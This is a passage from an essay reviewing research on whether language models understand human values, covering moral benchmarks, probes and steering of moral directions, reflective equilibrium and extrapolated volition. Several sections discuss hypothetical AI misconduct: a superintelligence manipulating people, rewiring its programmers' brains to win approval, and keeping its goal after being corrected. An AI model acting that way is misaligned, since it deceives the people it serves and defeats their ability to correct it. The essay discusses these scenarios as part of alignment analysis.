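Even a model with 3 billion parameters could list most of what the philosophers thought relevant, which supports the idea that text records moral considerations well and that models learn them early. The gap was larger in the ordinary answers, where the leading models were between about 10 and 18 points ahead of the small ones. Size may not be the cause, because newer small models did nearly as well as the leading ones on the full set of 500 public dilemmas. Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scored 72.4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 70.2%.

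Across 100 dilemmas and eleven models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra points concerned how to give good advice, such as suggesting practical steps or presenting both sides fairly. The philosophers more often added points about general duties and rights, and the models more often added points about deception. They were about level on consequences and harms. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not be moral considerations.

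They then looked for faults in the philosophers' rubrics. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 flagged many criteria as too specific and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The revisions changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9% to 89.3%.

That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because broader criteria are easier to meet and the models that rewrote them were among those being scored. If a philosopher's criterion asks for a solution that is both "suitable and humane", splitting or loosening it may make the test fairer, or it may remove the distinction the philosopher wanted to test. After the changes, Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, so the test gives little evidence about whether the stronger model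 judges better.

No people wrote ordinary answers under the same conditions, so a score of 70% cannot be compared with human performance. The rubrics also do not check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it. A model could mention the aunt's wishes, the brother's debts and the value of honesty, but give advice that ignores all three.

Lazar also worked on the study that used irrelevant details. He and Zhu accept that a model can do well on their test and still fail in messier situations. The dilemmas in MoReBench present relevant facts that have already been selected, so a high score doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 would pick out those facts from an untidy account. Some models from 2024 and early 2025 did worse than the public at this.

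## Have models learned connected moral concepts or separate fragments?

Even small models can list most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant to a dilemma. But a model trained on a fragmentary record might know that cruelty, cheating and betrayal are bad without having learned how they relate to each other, just as the survivors in MacIntyre's parable could recite parts of the periodic table without knowing why the elements are in that order. Researchers have looked for these connections in the numbers a model computes as it reads, and in whether its choices are consistent with each other.

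### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers, each producing 2,048 numbers per token. Averaging one layer's lists across the tokens in a sentence gives a single list, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions.

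To look for loyalty in that space, a researcher collects pairs of sentences that differ mainly in their moral content. One pair might be "He sold his friend's secret to a newspaper" and "He sold his friend's bicycle to a neighbour". A linear probe then gives each sentence a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈x₂₀₄₈ + b

Here x stands for the language model's numbers for the sentence. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the language model, until the betrayals score above zero and the neutral sentences score below it. The weights define a direction in the space, and a sentence scores higher the further it lies along that direction.

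A probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can fit almost any few dozen sentences, so only its results on new sentences count as evidence. If it sorts those correctly, the model contains information that separates the two kinds of sentence, but the model may never use this information when it answers. The probe may also have found something that merely accompanies betrayal in those sentences, such as an unpleasant tone.

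### Six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty, which was added to the theory later). The study mainly used OLMo-2 1B, before any post-training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentence pairs from handwritten examples, and each probe was trained on 32 of them. The probes classified nearly all the new sentences correctly, but each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

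Comparing the six directions with each other is more informative. This uses the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosines near 1 would mean that the model has one general detector of moral content, while cosines near 0 would mean that it has six unrelated detectors, as expected if it had learned separate fragments.

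The mean cosine between the directions for the six moral foundations was about 0.26, an angle of roughly 75 degrees. If all of this overlap comes from one component that the six directions share, that component makes up about a quarter of each direction's squared length, and the rest differs between foundations. Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes for six non-moral concepts: sentiment, formality, grammatical correctness, tense, number and topic. These probes were just as accurate, but the mean cosine between their directions was 0.013, or almost a right angle.

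The contrast shows that the method does not create overlap by itself, but the twentyfold difference is less impressive than it sounds. Cruelty and betrayal are both kinds of wrongdoing, whereas tense and topic are unrelated, so some extra overlap is unsurprising. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the shared component may be emotional charge and did not run the experiment that would separate it from moral content.

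A further check raises doubts about the individual directions. Reblitz-Richardson recalculated them in a larger OLMo model from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation. The care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences, and the two authority directions had a cosine of 0.07. Directions for different foundations within the original set were more similar, with cosines of about 0.4 by the same method. Five vignettes give a noisy estimate, but a direction labelled "care" evidently depends a lot on which sentences the researcher used.

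### When the pattern forms

The Allen Institute published copies of OLMo-2 1B from early in pretraining, so Reblitz-Richardson could track the directions as they formed. Pretraining proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the model's numbers once.

| Pretraining step | Mean cosine between the six directions | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
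| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | about 97% |

The overlap rose quickly and then declined slowly, as if the model first learned to recognise moral content in general and then became better at telling its kinds apart. Nobody had labelled the training text by foundation, so the pattern came from predicting ordinary text. Reblitz-Richardson writes that the pattern forms well before accuracy levels off, but the two rose nearly together and both had almost stopped rising by step 5,000.

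OLMo's directions did not divide into the individualizing and binding groups that psychologists expect, though the Norwegians' questionnaire answers roughly did. Care most often paired with purity, a binding foundation, perhaps because both concern protecting something vulnerable. But with only six directions to divide, no result could have been statistically significant.

When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm group the sentences by the larger model's internal activity, without giving it the foundations, the groups hardly matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So although the foundations can be read from the model's activity, they are not the main way it sorts moral sentences.

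### Dilemmas

If a model's moral concepts are connected, it should draw on both care and authority when a dilemma sets one against the other. Claude wrote 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of moral foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would leave the patient in agony for hours longer.

Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell each kind of dilemma from neutral sentences, then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane formed by the dilemma's two foundations. A share of 100% would mean that the dilemma's direction was purely a mixture of the two. The average share was 11.8% at each dilemma's best layer, compared with about 0.1% for a random direction. Planes formed by two foundations that were not in the dilemma shared 4.4%, because all the moral directions overlap somewhat. The dilemmas therefore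 draw on their own foundations, but not much.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the other 88% includes the conflict itself, and that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment cannot show that the judgment is unresolved, because the probes only separated dilemmas from neutral text and nobody asked the model for a verdict. Much of the 88% may also be style, since the dilemmas are little stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. Most of the difference between these two groups disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson kept only the moral directions.

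### Pushing a model along a direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing its activity along that direction and checking whether its answers change. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, half of them before post-training and half after. For each of the five usual foundations, they averaged each model's activity on about 200 short scenes of people violating that foundation, then subtracted its average activity on scenes of people breaking mere social conventions.

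This study found all five directions in every model that had not been through post-training, so it also traces the structure to pretraining. Post-training then made care easier to distinguish in the smaller Llama and purity easier to distinguish in Mistral, but it made all five foundations harder to distinguish in the smallest Qwen.

Yu and colleagues then added a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it answered the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire:

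new activity = old activity + α × direction

A positive α should raise the score for that foundation and a negative one should lower it. This happened, in steady proportion to α, in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models checked. But for each combination, the team chose the layer where steering had the largest steady effect, which makes success more likely.

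The effects also spread to related answers. When Yu and colleagues pushed models away from authority and towards care, scores on a separate questionnaire about values, such as concern for others and respect for tradition, moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases. Chance would give about half. Completely separate fragments would not move together like this. But the models varied a great deal. Four moved as predicted on all seven measures, which included a question about political views, and one moved as predicted on none. These results cover only the models' stated views, and the team did not test whether their conduct changed.

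### Morals that speakers leave unsaid

The directions worked less well on ordinary writing. Yu and colleagues tried them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Guessing would rank a post about a given foundation above a post with no moral content 50% of the time. In the typical model before post-training, the directions did so only 61% of the time for authority and 56% for loyalty.

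Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, offer an explanation. Models learn what words mean largely from the words that appear around them. "Solicitor" and "lawyer" appear in similar sentences, so a model represents them similarly. But people seldom state the moral of what they say, and listeners work it out from what they know about life. One dataset labels both "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" as defying authority. The two share almost no wording or subject matter, so learning the first helps little with the second. Liu and colleagues call this the pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

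To test the idea, researchers trained BERT to assign moral foundations and, for comparison, to tell positive from negative sentiment. On sentiment, BERT did nearly as well on new examples as on its training examples. On moral foundations, it did much worse on new examples, even where it had learned the training examples almost perfectly. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to as many as 210,000 examples brought sentiment accuracy close to 100%, but accuracy on moral foundations did not improve on one dataset and barely improved on the other.

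This looks like a defect that more data of the same kind cannot fix, but the labels may be part of the problem. Many people would call throwing a child out of his own birthday party unkind or unfair before they thought of authority. If annotators chose between reasonable labels somewhat arbitrarily, no model could reliably predict their choices, however much it trained. Liu and colleagues argue that the task cannot be too hard because BERT learned the training examples, but a model can also memorise arbitrary labels.

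Liu and colleagues also trained two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write a rule of thumb for each situation, such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs". Having the Mistral model name the foundation first raised the overlap between its wording and the human-written rule from 0.23 to 0.42 on one dataset. They then looked for the training examples that helped most with each new case, and concluded that the models still relied on similar meaning rather than a shared moral. Their evidence is weak, because even on the sentiment task, where learning worked well, only about half of the helpful examples had the same label as the new case, as expected by chance with two labels.

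The probing results seem to contradict the pragmatic dilemma, since 32 pairs were enough to find a direction that worked on new sentences. Directions found from plain statements also worked on the dilemma stories, where the moral text scored higher than its neutral partner more than 90% of the time. But Claude had written those sentences to illustrate a foundation, and the probes only had to separate them from neutral ones. When the probes had to judge one story at a time, the loyalty and authority probes did little better than chance.

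Both sets of results make sense if models have learned a good deal of structure for morals that writers make clear, and less for morals that readers must infer. That would also explain why models in Kilov and colleagues' experiment were weakest at noticing what mattered in a messy account. The evidence comes from models much smaller than today's best. The benefit of naming the foundation first also suggests that models that reason before answering could infer some of what the text leaves unsaid.

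### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

Connected concepts should also produce consistent judgments. For example, the judgments should be transitive: if a model judges act A worse than act B, and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Suppose it instead judges C worse than A. If u measured how wrong each act is, these answers would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible, so they can't have come from comparing how wrong the acts are.

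In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for such a ranking. They used seven kinds of wrong, splitting care into physical and emotional harm and including liberty, which makes 21 pairs. For each pair, a model read two one-sentence scenes and answered "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, so they did not need to ask repeatedly. They repeated the 21 choices with six groups of scenes, from severe to mild, and in both orders, giving 12 sets per model.

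They applied three standards to each set. The weak standard requires the model to favour, even slightly, the act that a single ranking puts higher in every pair. The strict standard requires a probability of at least 90% for that act in every pair. The third requires that some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the model's probabilities, which allows for a model that answers like a crowd. For example, if three people rank the acts from worst to best as ABC, BCA and CAB, each person is consistent, yet two out of three say that A is worse than B, that B is worse than C, and that C is worse than A.

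| Model | Weak standard, sets out of 12 | Strict standard | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |

No model met any standard in all 12 sets. But only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to make 21 choices fit a ranking, so a model choosing at random would pass the weak test about once in 400 attempts. The 36 passes out of 60 therefore show far more order than random choices would.

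Some of that order has nothing to do with morality. If the list of pairs always puts certain kinds of wrong first, a model that tends to pick the first option will produce a consistent ranking that flips when the order is reversed. Something like this happened with Grok. In one group of scenes it ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven people, but with the order reversed it ranked her second from the bottom. Only GPT-5.2 gave the same consistent ranking in both orders, in two of the six groups. Some of the changes in its other rankings and in DeepSeek's were small swaps between neighbours, which are easier to excuse because the researchers had grouped scenes of similar severity.

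Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid most of this variation. For four of the five models, the average gave a tidy ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the mildest, much as most people rank them. But for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 rankings that went into it. Studies that report only a model's average moral priorities may therefore describe a ranking the model never uses.

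For this test, Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning so that they could read the probabilities of the first token. They do not know whether reasoning first would make the choices more consistent. They also left out Claude, which does not provide these probabilities.

### Connected in the wrong way

Models can also represent different moral concepts as oddly similar. In all 14 models that Yu and colleagues studied, loyalty and authority were almost indistinguishable, and in 12 of them fairness was closer to authority than to care. A model that barely separates loyalty from obedience might misread a worker who goes on strike, since she is loyal to her colleagues but defies her employer, although the team did not test this. They suspect that rewarding compliance during training pushed these concepts together.

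Unusual connections between moral concepts are not always mistakes. Yu and colleagues cite research in which fairness was not consistently linked to care in some non-Western samples either. It is also uncertain how models connect these concepts. Reblitz-Richardson most often found purity next to care, whereas Yu and colleagues found it far from all the other concepts in 12 models.

Even a clear and stable map of moral concepts could be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning, rusting and breathing with phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things released, but it did not exist. Moral outlooks can also be connected but wrong. When talkie condemned interracial marriage, it gave a reason that fitted its other beliefs about race.

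GPT-5.2's most stable rankings raise the same difficulty. Whichever scenario came first, it judged a man who tells his fiancée to switch to his political party to be worse than a runner who takes a shortcut to win a marathon. People in a national online panel had rated the runner worse, at 3.4 versus 2.9 on a five-point scale. Both rankings are consistent, so transitivity gives no reason to prefer one. Choosing between them would take an argument about what is wrong with controlling a partner and with cheating in a race.

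## What would count as understanding human values better than people do?

Whether GPT-5.2 or the people surveyed better understood the controlling fiancé and the cheating runner depends on what "better" means. It could mean predicting people's judgements and choices better than they can themselves, knowing what they would endorse after reflection, or knowing what is actually right.

A system can predict people's moral judgments accurately without knowing what they would think after reflection. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) gives the example of whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose a hospital plans to test a new heart valve on forty pigs and then kill them. A system predicts that 60% of the public will approve, and a poll finds exactly that. But half of those who approve do so only because they believe that pigs hardly feel pain,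 and they would change their minds if they saw the evidence. Only 30% would approve after reflection, so a system that treated the poll as the public's considered view would be badly wrong.

Even the 30% figure does not settle whether the experiment is right, because everyone who took part in the reflection would be human, and people might undervalue pigs however long they thought about it. A system could also be right about the pigs but bad at predicting polls, like a reformer who wrongly assumes that the public already agrees with her.

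### Predicting people's judgements

Models already predict some judgements very well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and models estimated the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, less than any participant. When its estimates were rounded to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 of the 555. With the same rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 beat between 96% and 99% of participants.

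The comparison favours the models because participants gave their own opinions rather than trying to guess the average. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating on a bus, but knows that other people mind, would honestly rate it a 9 and be scored as less accurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared norm, though they accept that a future study could also ask people to predict the average.

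The models also tended to misjudge scenarios in the same direction, which is what a shared gap in the record would produce. People gave mumbling at the movies an average of 4.0, while the models' estimates were between 1.0 and 1.9. Mumbling sounds rude in general, but in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk. A little of this overlap is due to chance, because only about 40 people rated each scenario and any random error in their average shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

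A model can also predict people's judgements accurately without revealing the reasons for them. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) makes this point about models trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It proposes using such models to find where existing theories fall short, since if a model predicts people's choices much better than a theory does, the theory has missed some regularity. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, gives a similar warning about a *Nature* study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

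Whether people's views would change on reflection depends largely on their reasons. A model might correctly predict that people object more to experiments on dogs than on pigs. Evidence of pigs' intelligence could change their minds if they object because they think dogs are more intelligent, but probably not if they simply love dogs.

### Reflective equilibrium

In 1971, John Rawls set out an account of reflection that he called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is calm, well informed and unable to gain from the answer. She looks for general principles that fit and explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until they all agree.

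Suppose she accepts three claims:

1. Scientists may experiment on pigs to develop medical treatments.
2. They may not do the same to a human being whose mental abilities are no greater than a pig's.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

She cannot consistently hold all three. She might give up the first and oppose the experiments, or give up the third and conclude that being human matters in itself. She could also give up the second, though few people would. Whichever she gives up, she has to test her revised view against other cases. If being human matters in itself, for example, what would she say about an intelligent alien?

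In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only makes their existing moral views consistent with each other. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant knowledge from other fields, such as what biologists know about pain in pigs. They may have to give up any of their original judgements. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish this process, because there are too many principles and arguments to consider. A system that could read them all and check them against thousands of cases would have an advantage.

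Critics object that someone who starts out convinced that killing at random is a duty might end up with a consistent outlook that includes that belief. Defenders reply that a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism could also follow the usual procedures and reach absurd results, and that people don't consider this a flaw in the scientific method.

A more practical dispute is about which judgements to start from. Rawls allowed people to discard judgements they have little confidence in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels some pull towards equality. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones most likely to correct him. A developer who trained a model only on confident, widely shared verdicts would risk the same loss.

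### Extrapolating what people want

In reflective equilibrium, people do the reflecting themselves. Some early writers on AI safety proposed having a machine work out where that reflection would lead, because they thought nobody could write human values down directly.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) makes the case with a story about a "Golem Genie". The genie will return in fifty years and impose on the whole universe whatever consistent moral principles you give it. It is immensely powerful and takes its instructions literally. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience forever. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire them to want nothing except to lie on the ground. A rule against harming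 people does not help much, because someone has to define "harm", and sometimes every available action harms somebody.

They also cited evidence that people do not know their own values well enough to write them down. In a 2005 experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Few noticed, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. One reason they gave was "I like her smile", though the woman they had chosen was not smiling.

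The story of the genie is a good argument against short formulas, but a weaker one against learning values from a large body of text. Anyone who hears the story sees at once that the outcomes are terrible, and a model trained on what people write can learn to see this too. Muehlhauser and Helm considered machines that learn ethics from examples. They worried that such a machine might pick up a coincidental pattern, or meet situations so new that its examples were no guide, and the second worry is still serious.

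They recommended building on the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his "volition", and proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

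The last two conditions go beyond correcting factual mistakes. If Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but also wishes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should extrapolate a Fred who no longer hates anyone. Yudkowsky named three problems that could arise in such extrapolation. Spread means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, muddle means that they contradict each other, and distance means that they would be hard to explain to the person today. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop, visibly and safely.

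According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. It still usefully describes what a system would have to know to understand people's values better than they do. Such a system could easily find the people who approve of the heart valve experiment only because they are mistaken about pain, but it would have a harder time with the woman with three inconsistent claims, because she may already have all the relevant facts.

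### Does reflection lead everyone to the same place?

She can make her views consistent in three ways, and her choice may depend on chance. If she visits a pig farm before she reads a defence of human dignity, she may decide to oppose the experiments. In the other order, she may decide to support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders reply that people who know about such effects can allow for them, for example by considering the cases in several orders.

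Differences between people may be larger still. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people would agree after much more reflection. People with very different ideals can all want better health, because health is useful for nearly everything. But once technology can provide almost anything, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences may want very different futures.

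They compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. In the simplest version, each takes n steps of one metre in random directions, and the typical (root-mean-square) distance between them is:

distance = √(2n) metres

The typical distance between the two walkers is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. But a random walk leaves out anything that might draw them together. A shared human psychology, or a moral truth that careful thinkers tend to find, could act like a valley that both walkers descend into. The comparison therefore shows how present agreement could give way to disagreement, but not that it will.

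It is also unclear what counts as proper reflection. Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Reading it might enlighten him or corrupt him, but either way he would say afterwards that it had enlightened him. Asking which method of reflection he would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like voting on the best voting system.

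Carlsmith also imagines "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to build an intricate machine of light and mirrors whose value he cannot explain, and says that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have understood something precious, or the process that created him may have replaced Carlsmith's values with others. Carlsmith still expects many of his possible future selves to agree about some things, and few would want to fill the universe with helium, for instance.

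If reflection can lead the woman to several conclusions, even a system that understood her perfectly could not give her a single answer. It would still understand her values far better than she does now, because it could tell her which experiences would lead her to oppose the experiments, which would lead her to support them, and which of her present beliefs she would have to give up in each case.

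### Human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy as, among other things, a way to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" or "cruel" means from a limited range of situations, and philosophers ask how the word applies outside that range. AI researchers call the equivalent problem for a trained model out-of-distribution generalisation, which means behaving well on inputs unlike those in its training. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and is a lead author of its constitution for Claude, but he wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

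Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct extension. Two people who share a concern for animals might extend it to medical experiments differently without either making a mistake. People may still care about extending it in their own way, even though they could not describe that way and it depends on accidents of human psychology. He therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of "correct" philosophy. Intelligent aliens would probably develop methods similar to ours for judging whether a new technology is safe, because the technology works or fails regardless of who judges it, but they would not necessarily develop similar ethics.

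If Carlsmith is right, great intelligence alone would not lead a system to reason about pigs as people would on reflection. It would have to learn this from people, a process he compares to being brought up in a culture. He expects very advanced systems to manage it, since a system that is better than humans at everything will also be better at predicting how humans would extend their concepts. His main concern is whether it would use that knowledge in its own decisions.

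His most pressing example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is manipulative, but are much less sure about emotional rhetoric. A highly capable AI could foresee how someone would respond to almost any choice of words, to a degree no parent or advertiser can. Suppose it wants to respect people's autonomy and is unsure whether some way of talking to them is acceptable. It could ask, but it may know that they will say yes if it phrases the question one way and no if it phrases it another. It would then have to decide which phrasing is acceptable before it could ask. In other cases the situation may be too complicated for people to understand, or there may be no time to ask.

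This also causes trouble for endorsement after reflection as a standard. A system that can steer a person's reflection could lead her to endorse the pig experiments or to reject them, and either way she would sincerely report that she had thought it through. The standard therefore has to exclude manipulated reflection, but people have not settled which influences count as manipulation.

Carlsmith thinks this matters only up to a point. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to see that lying about one's motives or killing people is wrong. Many borderline questions have low stakes, and an AI that is unsure can often ask. Its concept of honesty also does not have to match the human one exactly, as long as the two agree in the cases that matter. But he thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, and that this problem is urgent because people will rely on AIs while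 they are still working out how to make them safe.

He also points out that nobody can check moral reasoning against results, whereas forecasters can at least practise on short-term predictions and see how they did. People may eventually agree about the pigs, but that would not prove them right.

### Moral realism and anti-realism

Moral realists and anti-realists disagree about whether there is anything for people to be right about. Realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or would think after reflection. On their view, if the pig experiments are wrong, they would still be wrong if everybody approved of them. Anti-realists deny this, but many still believe that people make moral mistakes, because a person's present opinion can differ from what she would think if she were better informed or more consistent.

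A moral realist has some reason to expect a far more intelligent system to discover moral truths that people have missed, but how much reason depends on what kind of facts those truths are. Naturalists think moral facts are part of the natural world, perhaps facts about suffering and flourishing. On that view, a system that knew exactly what a pig experiences would be much closer to knowing how pigs should be treated. Non-naturalists think moral facts are a separate kind of fact, which no amount of science can reveal. Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes the difficulty non-naturalists have in explaining why human intuitions should match such facts at all, even after long reflection. The same difficulty would apply to a system that learned its intuitions from human writing.

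An anti-realist would expect the system to correct people's factual beliefs and expose their inconsistencies, but not to discover further moral facts. Systems with different starting values could know everything about pigs and still disagree about the experiments. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that ethics has many "free parameters". Even people who agree that only pleasure matters have to decide which experiences are best. If no fact settles this, there is little reason to expect different methods of reflection to give the same answer.

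History does not clearly favour either side. Realists can point to the abolition of slavery and the spread of equal rights as signs that people gradually discover moral truths. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people judge the past by present values, so history will seem to have moved towards those values. Victims of past wrongs also often organised and argued on their own behalf, which pigs and the 200 million chickens people kill each day cannot do.

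Agreement between AI systems would not be good evidence at the moment either. If every leading model came to oppose the pig experiments, that might only be because they learned from similar text, as presumably happened with mumbling in cinemas. Agreement between systems that learned from very different sources would be better evidence.

The dispute affects how serious a poor record is. For a realist, human moral writing is evidence about something beyond itself, as old astronomical tables are evidence about the planets. Astronomers could correct the tables by observing the sky and improving their theories. A sufficiently good moral reasoner might likewise correct the record, although it would have no comparable way to make observations. For an anti-realist, human values come from people's own attitudes, so a system could recover an unrecorded concern only by studying people more closely or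 inferring it from their other concerns.

Suppose a system condemned the pig experiments, but everyone would still approve of them after unlimited, unmanipulated reflection. A moral realist would have to take seriously that the system might have discovered a moral truth, while an anti-realist would conclude that it had values of its own, however well it understood ours.

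## Would a system that understands the world better also understand human values better?

People's values affect what they do. A system that predicted the world well would have to predict which jobs people take, what they quarrel about and whom they forgive, and it could hardly do this without some understanding of their values. If so, a poor written record of ethics may be only a temporary handicap, because a capable enough system could infer people's values from everything else it knew about them. This argument is about what people value, so it does not depend on whether moral realism is true.

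### Would an intelligent machine misread its instructions?

An early version of the argument came out of a dispute between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Yudkowsky. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that could recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building that ability into much more intelligent machines as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful AI built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

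*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) extends this reply to a family of stories. In one, an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, a superintelligence finds it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this. He thinks it inconsistent to imagine a machine that is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet believes benevolence could mean forcing people into jars.

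Loosemore traces the stories to an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that the machine never questions its reasoning once it has reached a conclusion. But a very intelligent machine would know that its information goes out of date, that its probability estimates contain errors and that it often has to cut a search short. If its programmers told it that the drip was a mistake, it would have good reason to believe them. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would operate on their brains without asking first.

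Sotala, who had earlier argued for the other side, came to accept much of this in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*. Suppose programmers test an AI by asking it to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights, and write a sonnet and defend its wording. Each task requires the AI to work out what the programmers mean. A machine that took "make people happy" to mean a dopamine drip would probably have misunderstood the earlier requests too, and the programmers would have noticed long before they gave it any power. Language models have largely confirmed this, since they constantly interpret ambiguous requests and usually do it well.

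*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* argues, against Loosemore, that a machine could accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong without ever treating its goal as a mistake. For example, its goal might be to make people's brain chemistry resemble certain samples. If the programmers say they meant something else, the machine can believe them completely and still keep its goal, because the goal does not mention what they meant. Loosemore's argument therefore gives good reason to expect an intelligent machine to know what people want, but much less reason to expect the machine to pursue it.

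### Wentworth's argument from prediction

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed a more careful version for systems that learn by prediction (Wentworth, 2020, *Alignment By Default*). He begins with an objection to his own view. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in one sense it would contain their values, just as their bodies do. But nothing in it would be labelled as friendship or shame, so anyone who wanted to use those values would have to find out which patterns of molecules amounted to them. Wentworth concludes that predictive power alone is not enough, and that the hard part is pointing to the values inside the system.

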